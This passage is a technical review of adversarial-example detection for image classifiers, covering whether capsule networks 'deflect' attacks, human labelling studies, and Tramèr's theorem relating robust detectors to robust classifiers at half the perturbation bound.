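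The first premise is sound, but it excuses only one of three possible outcomes when the network gives the target label:

| What people see | Verdict on the network's label |
|---|---|
| the target class | correct, so the attack is deflected |
| the original class | wrong, so the attack has succeeded |
| another class, or nothing recognisable | wrong, although the image has also lost its original meaning |

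### Similar classes and sample pictures

In 2019 Qin and colleagues gave two kinds of evidence for the second premise. They reasoned that a network that relies on the same features as people should be easier to push from "shirt" to "T-shirt" than from "bag" to "sweater". To test this, they ran targeted R-PGD on Fashion-MNIST with ε = 25/255 and plotted the success rate for every pair of source and target classes. Only the capsule network's rates depended strongly on how alike the two classes look.

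The grid measures success but not visual similarity, which readers have to judge by eye. Qin's doctoral dissertation, *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, still calls success "proportional" to visual similarity. Even if the pattern is not just the result of a weak attack, it does not establish deflection, because a shirt that the network labels a T-shirt may still look like a shirt.

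The second kind of evidence was a set of SVHN images, all attacked with the target label 0, that had fooled each network and escaped its detector. Many of those made for the capsule network looked like zeros, which rarely happened with the convolutional networks. Qin and colleagues drew the examples at random. Selecting only undetected images is also a minor concern for SVHN, because 79.2% of all targeted R-PGD attacks on the capsule network fooled it undetected. On Fashion-MNIST, only 29.8% did, so the undetected images could have been mostly ones that already resembled the target.

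R-PGD may cause some of the resemblance, because lowering the reconstruction error moves the image towards the decoder's reconstruction of a zero. But it has the same effect on images made to attack the convolutional network with class-conditional reconstruction, so this cannot fully explain why the images made to attack the capsule network changed more.

### Asking people for labels

In 2020, the designers of the three-part capsule system tested the second premise by asking people to label images produced by their attack, CC-PGD. The designers found that undetected images often resembled the target class, and concluded that such images were no longer adversarial.

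How much this improves the system's record depends on how often it happens. The rate of genuine failures is

undetected rate × (1 − share of undetected images that people label as the target).

On CIFAR-10 the undetected rate was 28.9%. If people saw the target in half of those images, about 14% of all attacks would still be genuine failures. For that share to fall to 3%, people would have to see the target in nine out of ten of the undetected images.

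The answer options can strongly affect the results of a labelling study. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably anticipate a machine's labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes the agreement between people and networks as weak, and almost at chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. People who can choose only between the original and target classes cannot report seeing neither. A list of all ten digits gives less of a hint, but people must still choose a digit when the picture is unreadable.

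Some small images are also ambiguous before anyone attacks them. The 2019 capsule network mislabelled 10.7% of unaltered SVHN images and 9.6% of unaltered Fashion-MNIST images, and the convolutional networks had similar error rates. Many SVHN images include part of a neighbouring digit, which a participant might report instead. A labelling study therefore needs people's labels for the original images as a baseline. If people chose the target for 60% of attacked images and 8% of the originals, the attack would account for 52 percentage points.

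An ambiguous image also needs labels from several people who are paying attention. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), 400 participants identified digits designed to make people disagree. The researchers excluded 154 participants for failing check questions, which left about six answers per image.

### How far small changes sway people

People are slightly sensitive to adversarial perturbations even when the picture's class remains obvious. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, one version was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants were asked which was more cat-like. They had unlimited time to answer. When pixel values changed by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale,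 participants chose the version altered towards the class in question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to create the images chose that version 85.3% of the time.

Veerabadran and colleagues found that larger perturbations affected people more, but people labelling a single image made few errors even at ε = 16, the bound in the 2020 capsule tests on SVHN. If people regularly gave the target label to attacks on the capsule network at that bound, ordinary sensitivity to perturbations would not explain it. The comparison is loose, because Veerabadran and colleagues used photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, which are much larger than SVHN images and harder to mistake for something else.

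Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a convolutional network on adversarial images and attacked it on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the same bound as in the capsule tests. The network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. GPT-4 and three members of the research team then labelled the images it got wrong.

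An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those (about 284), most of the people made the same mistake as the network. About 11% of the successful attacks were therefore deflected, although the network had neither capsules nor a decoder. If the same share were deflected for the capsule system on CIFAR-10, its rate of genuine failures would fall only from 28.9% to about 26%.

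These attacks could aim for any wrong label, including the most similar class, which should make deflection easier than with the random targets in the capsule tests. However, there were only three raters, and they knew the purpose of the study. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy on the originals was roughly 25 percentage points higher. They still mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, so some of these images were hard to recognise before the attack.

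*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same effect in a defence that does not use capsules. Some attacks on CIFAR-100 images, within the same bound of 8/255, changed what people saw to match the network's new label. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that attacks fool people more easily when the targeted network has been made robust. Deflection may therefore result from robustness in general rather than from capsules in particular.

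### Do capsule networks see what people see?

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) provide an independent test of Qin and colleagues' broader suggestion that capsule networks rely on human-like features. They altered random noise until one MNIST model detected one digit and a second model detected another. Thirty people then rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones for how likely each of the ten digits was to be present.

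The nine models included the original capsule network and another capsule network that based its answer on reconstructions. The reconstruction version predicted people's ratings significantly better than the original. When the researchers paired the reconstruction version with a model that only learns to map images to labels, people viewing the resulting image almost always recognised the digit that the reconstruction version had detected. This supports the idea that reconstruction brings a network closer to human judgement, and suggests that capsules alone do not.

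However, analysis by synthesis, the slow method that fits a separate generative model for each digit, predicted people's ratings even better. When Golan and colleagues compared it with the reconstruction version on images in which the two detected different digits, people mostly saw the digit that analysis by synthesis had detected. So in some images the reconstruction version confidently detects a digit that people do not see. The average of the other participants' ratings predicted each participant's ratings more accurately than any model did.

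Robustness to small perturbations does not guarantee human-like judgement either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which a pair of robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in these pairs agreed with the participants about half the time on the pictures made using it. The average had to be 50%, because one classifier in each pair always matched the participant's choice and the other did not. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. None of these experiments tested the three-part capsule system.

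### What an attacker can still do

The deflection argument concerns individual images. To extend it to the whole system, the designers would have to show that an attacker cannot evade detection without making the image look like the target class. Any undetected adversarial image that still looks like the original is a counterexample, however many others are deflected. An attacker can also inspect the results and submit only the images that still look like the originals.

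The Carlini-Wagner attack probably produces many images that escape the 2019 detector without looking like another digit. On SVHN, 90% of the targeted attacks fooled the capsule network and went undetected. Michels and colleagues needed an average L2 change of 0.60 to fool a different capsule network on the same dataset. In a 32 by 32 picture with 3,072 colour values, that typically changes each value by less than 3 on the 0–255 scale, whereas R-PGD could change each value by up to 25. If the detector's network needed changes of a similar size, few of the undetected pictures would have looked convincingly like another digit. The three-part system resists this attack much better, at least on CIFAR-10.

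The images may also resemble the target class more than evasion requires, because PGD-style attacks normally use all their steps. Stopping each attack at its first success would show how much of the original's appearance an attacker can keep. A larger perturbation bound also leaves more room to turn a 4 into a real 3, so a high share of deflected attacks is more impressive at 8/255 than at 25/255.

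Whether deflection protects the system's owner depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter gains nothing if the classifier labels it harmless only when it also looks harmless to people, because it then no longer shows them the banned content. But an attacker might alter the scan of a cheque so that a 1 becomes a 7. The classifier correctly reads a 7, as would any human checker, and the bank still pays the wrong amount. The bank would want a detector that rejects altered images even when people agree with the classifier's label.

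## A mathematical link between detecting and classifying

The audits broke detectors one at a time, which left open the possibility that the next one would hold. Tramèr proved that any detector that withstands every perturbation of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every perturbation of size ε/2, without collecting more data. The classifier would be far too slow to use. But robust classifiers are hard to build, so a detector that implies an extraordinarily good one deserves suspicion.

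### The two robust errors

Let g be a classifier and its detector combined, so that g(x) is either a label or ⊥, meaning "reject". Let f be a classifier that always gives a label. For an ordinary image x with the correct label y, the theorem uses three error rates:

- The clean error of g is the share of ordinary images that g mislabels or rejects, so that g(x) ≠ y.
- The robust error of f at distance ε is the share of images for which at least one x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y.
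- The robust error with detection of g at distance ε is the share of images for which g(x) ≠ y, or at least one x′ within ε of x gets a wrong label, so that g(x′) is neither y nor ⊥.

Both robust errors count an image as lost if a single bad perturbation exists, whether or not any known attack would find it.

The theorem holds for any metric, including L2 and L∞. A metric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. If g has a clean error of α and a robust error with detection of β at distance ε, then there is an explicit classifier f with a clean error of at most α and a robust error of at most β at distance ε/2.

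### The construction and its proof

Given a possibly altered image x′, the classifier f works as follows:

1. Run g on x′. If g accepts the image, return its label.
2. If g rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that g accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose g is robust on the original image x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x′. Because g is robust on x, it accepts x and labels it y. Since x is within ε/2 of x′, the search has at least one accepted image to find.

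The search may find an image z other than x, but z gets the right label too. Both x and z are within ε/2 of x′, so by the triangle inequality z is within ε of x. Within that distance, g either rejects an image or labels it y. Since g accepted z, it labels z as y. The same argument covers step 1, where z is x′ itself.

Therefore, f is robust at ε/2 on every image where g is robust at ε, so the robust error of f is at most β. On unaltered images, f gives the same label as g whenever g gives one, and answering where g would have rejected cannot raise its error, so the clean error of f is at most α.

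### An example on a number line

Suppose an image is a single number and there are two ordinary images, a cat at 0 and a dog at 3. A detector labels every number below 0.5 "cat" and every number above 2.5 "dog", and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 2 because it outputs "cat" or rejects between −2 and 2, and outputs "dog" or rejects between 1 and 5. No classifier could be robust at that distance, because the numbers from 1 to 2 are within 2 of both images and would need both labels. The theorem guarantees that a classifier robust at a distance of 1 exists.

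| Detector | Altered cat | Search range | Accepted numbers in that range | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" below 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 | −0.1 to 0.5, all "cat" | cat |
| "cat" below 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.6 | 2.5 to 2.6, all "dog" | dog |
| "cat" only below −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 | none | a guess |

In the first row, the search range includes the original cat at 0, and every accepted number in the range has the right label. In the second row, the attacker has moved the cat by more than 1, so the original is outside the search range and the search finds only dogs. In the third row, the detector rejects the original cat, which is a false positive, so the search may find nothing. The theorem allows for this because rejecting the original cat already counts as a detector error on that image.

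Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender writes each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If one or two bits flip, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But the receiver can correct the error only if a single bit flipped, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is nearer, so that 010 becomes 000.

### The price of the search

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With ε/2 = 4/255, each can take up to nine whole-number values, so the search may cover 9 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with 2,932 digits. A gradient search might find an accepted image quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to find one.

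The construction uses the finished detector unchanged, so it needs no new training images. Tramèr's case for taking such a slow classifier seriously depends on this, because he argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but fails on new ones. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that greater robustness requires more data, regardless of computing power. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether this is true in general. If unlimited computing power could produce much better classifiers from the same data, a detector that implied such a classifier would be less surprising.

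Limits that apply to every classifier, however slow, also carry over to detectors. If every classifier with a clean error of at most α has a robust error of at least β at distance ε, then every detector with that clean error has a robust error with detection of at least β at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

### From a classifier back to a detector

Tramèr also proves a converse. A classifier with a robust error of β at distance ε/2 yields a detector whose clean error and robust error with detection at distance ε are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input.

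Suppose the classifier is robust on x, so that everything within ε/2 of x has the label y. The detector then accepts x. If it also accepted some wrongly labeled x′ within ε of x, everything within ε/2 of x′ would have that same wrong label. But the point halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both and cannot have two labels, so no such x′ exists.

On the number line, a classifier that divides cats from dogs at 1.5 is robust at a distance of 1. The converse turns it into the example's detector, which rejects the numbers from 0.5 to 2.5. The paper states the converse for any metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, and under some metrics there may not be one. If the distance is the number of changed pixels, for example, two images that differ in three pixels have no image halfway between them. Under L2 and L∞, a halfway point always exists as long as pixels can take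 fractional values.

Unlike the original theorem, the converse involves a loss of clean accuracy. The detector rejects every ordinary image close to the classifier's decision boundary, so its accuracy on ordinary images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### Checking published claims

Most researchers would doubt a report of a classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, because the best one in Tramèr's comparison reached about 79%. By the theorem, a detector that reaches 90% at 8/255 implies such a classifier, even though the detector result sounds more modest.

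Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where the designers had not reported a robust error with detection, he calculated an upper limit by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the clean error. For a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, tested on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of L2 norm up to 4, these were 20%, 19% and 5%. The total is 44%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% robust accuracy against perturbations up to half that size. Adding the three rates may count some images twice, so the claimed robustness could be even higher than he calculated.

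For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier more robust than any known. The margins varied widely. A detector by Miller and colleagues implied a robust accuracy of 75%, when the best classifier reached 30%, while one by Yu and colleagues implied 7%, compared with 5%. Raghuram and colleagues' claim on MNIST was plainly impossible, because their test allowed an L2 change of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. Within that limit, an attacker can often submit a genuine digit of another class, which the detector ought to accept.

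Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their detection rates as estimates of the worst case. A designer who claimed only to catch FGSM could fairly object. Tramèr thinks the designers who did test detector-aware attacks probably used weak ones.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise test was one of the two that passed, because its claimed 66% at 8/255 was lower than the 79% that classifiers reached at 4/255, but outside researchers had already broken it completely.

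None of the 14 detectors uses steganalysis or capsule networks. The closest is Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's system, which reconstructs its input for each class. Its results implied 80% accuracy against perturbations of size 13/255, compared with 44% for the best classifier.

For the 2020 capsule system on CIFAR-10, the same sum combines a clean error of 7.4%, a false positive rate of 5% and an undetected rate under CC-PGD of 28.9%. The total is 41.3%, which implies a classifier with 58.7% robust accuracy at 4/255. Better classifiers already existed, so the capsule system passes this check, although its designers tested only targeted attacks.

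Liu and colleagues' results for their steganalysis detector are less plausible as worst-case results. Against the iterative attack with ε = 8/255, the two error rates of enhanced SRM total 2.4%. VGG-16 labels about 71% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so the implied classifier would have a robust accuracy of roughly 69% at 4/255. As of 2026, no classifier on the main public leaderboard has reached that figure.

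### Robust classifiers in 2026

That leaderboard is RobustBench, which tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed its 186 models. The most robust in each category were:

| Images | Bound | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
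| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer models. Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifiers, which correctly label 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 91% of ImageNet photographs.

These figures update Tramèr's check. In 2018 Lee and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector whose results imply at least 81% robust accuracy with detection at 20/255, and therefore a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 59% at that bound. The best model on the leaderboard in 2026 reaches 75.28% at 8/255, and it can't do better at 10/255 because the larger bound gives the attacker more freedom. The 2018 detector therefore still implies a classifier at least five percentage points better than any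 on the leaderboard.

The real gap is probably much wider. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a much smaller network on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255 and 33.30% at 12/255.

However, the check can only compare a claim with the classifiers of its time, and newer classifiers have probably surpassed at least one of the suspicious claims. Ma and Liu's ImageNet detector implied 68% accuracy at 1/255, when the best classifier reached 55%. The current best classifier reaches 62.12% at 4/255 and 78.80% with no attack, so it may well exceed 68% at 1/255.

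### Detectors with a proof

Some researchers prove that their detector works instead of testing it with attacks. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) trains a classifier together with a method that can often prove that no perturbation within the bound changes the label. The system flags any incoming image for which the proof fails, so it catches every adversarial image within the bound but also flags some ordinary ones. It is a fast approximation of the detector in Tramèr's converse, and it attempts a proof instead of the impossible search.

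*Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter) instead gives the network an extra "abstain" class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) adds several abstain classes, and its toy example shows why more than one can help. Ordinary data cluster around 0 and adversarial data around −10 and 10. A single linear boundary can separate only one of the adversarial clusters from the ordinary data and gets about 34% of cases wrong, while two boundaries bring the error below 10%.

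Both detectors can use interval bound propagation to prove robustness. This method passes the lowest and highest possible value of every pixel through the network. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the final scores. An image passes if, for every allowed perturbation, each wrong class scores lower than either the correct class or an abstain class. The limits are loose, so the method may fail to prove robustness that exists.

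The table gives the proved results on CIFAR-10. For the detector with several abstain classes, Baharlouei and colleagues used a slower method with tighter limits. The last column shows results for the certified classifier that Tramèr used for comparison, at half the detector's bound.

| Detector | Bound | Accuracy on ordinary images | Proved robust accuracy | Certified classifier at half the bound |
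|---|---|---|---|---|
| One abstain class | 8/255 | 44.40% | 36.37% | 39% |
| Several abstain classes | 8/255 | 43.28% | 42.45% | 39% |
| One abstain class | 16/255 | 33.63% | 32.08% | 33% |
| Several abstain classes | 16/255 | 33.75% | 37.19% | 33% |

Tramèr noticed that the single-abstain results closely match the classifier's, and took this as evidence that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification at half the distance. The robust accuracy reported in the last row is higher than the classifier's, but it is also higher than the same network's accuracy on ordinary images, which is impossible under Tramèr's definition. Baharlouei and colleagues count an ordinary image as robust even if the network rejects it, while Tramèr counts that as an error. Under his definition, the last row's robust accuracy could be at most 33.75%, almost the same as the classifier's 33%.

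At 8/255, the detector with several abstain classes may be about three percentage points ahead of the classifier. This does not contradict the theorem, which would only imply a slow classifier with 42% robust accuracy at 4/255. Adversarially trained classifiers already exceed 75% at 4/255, though that accuracy is not proved. The paper's figures need some caution, because it also reports that PGD fooled a nearly identical network on 60.29% of images at 8/255, more than the proved maximum of 57.55%. The two tests must have used different networks or different counting rules.

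The guarantees are expensive. These networks mislabel or reject more than half of all ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so nobody would deploy them.

### What abstaining can gain

Other theoretical work studies the trade-offs of rejecting images. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, start with a classifier that abstains on every input within a certain distance of its decision boundary, much like the detector in Tramèr's converse. They then train the classifier and its abstention region together, with an objective that explicitly trades robustness against accuracy. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that such a trade-off exists however the region is chosen.

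*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves that abstaining helps networks in which a small change to the image can move the internal features a long way. Lowering the algorithm's threshold τ makes a wrong label less likely, but the algorithm then answers "don't know" more often, including on natural images.

Tramèr's theorem shows that, for perturbations within a given distance of the original image, allowing a system to abstain can at most double the perturbation it withstands, compared with a classifier that can take arbitrarily long to run. Doubling is still useful, and a fast detector might do far better than any fast classifier.

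### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not rule out a fast, robust detector, even if no fast classifier is robust at half the distance. Tramèr considers it implausible that his construction could be made efficient. Researchers have designed artificial tasks for which learning a robust classifier is computationally infeasible, but the theorem does not show that learning a detector for them is equally hard.

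The theorem also does not cover attackers who ignore the detector. Both robust errors depend on the worst perturbation within the bound, so a detector may catch nearly every FGSM image, but that result would not imply anything about classification. The steganalysis results against such attackers are therefore compatible with the theorem.

Tramèr says the result extends easily to randomised detectors but gives no proof. One way to extend it is to search for an image to which the detector gives the same label more than half the time. This works for every original image on which the detector errs less than half the time under every perturbation, and it at most doubles the bound on the robust error.

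A defence with a secret key can be useful even if undetected adversarial images exist, as long as an attacker without the key cannot find them. The theorem counts every such image as a failure, whether or not an attacker can find it. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, publish their defence's algorithm but keep a key secret, and report that the defence resists well-known attacks.

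In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study defenders who keep a secret and attackers who have limited computing power but may submit any input. They prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that beats all much weaker defenders or a defence that withstands all much weaker attackers. "Much weaker" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources.

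The guarantee for the defence is weak. In one setting, an attack must either leave the error at 54% or less, or change the share of flagged inputs by at least 0.1 percentage points. A change of 0.1 points would hardly help to pick out the attacked images.

They also construct a task on which no efficient detector can work. Each ordinary input contains a public encryption key, a bit in plain text and an encrypted copy of that bit, and that bit is the correct label. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another, chosen independently, in plain text. The correct label is now the encrypted bit, which the defender can't read, so any answer is wrong about half the time. Distinguishing the altered input from an ordinary one would require breaking the encryption. Photographs do not contain encrypted labels, so the example shows only that undetectable attacks are possible in principle.

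Some attacks on images have no suitable distance either. An adversarial patch, for example, may cover any one small square of the picture. If two altered images have patches in opposite corners, each differs from the original by one small patch, but a single patch covering the differences between them would have to span the whole picture. Patch size therefore violates the triangle inequality, so the proof does not apply to patch attacks.

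The theorem also assumes that the original label stays correct for every image within ε of the original, so it cannot show whether the capsule system's deflected attacks are failures.
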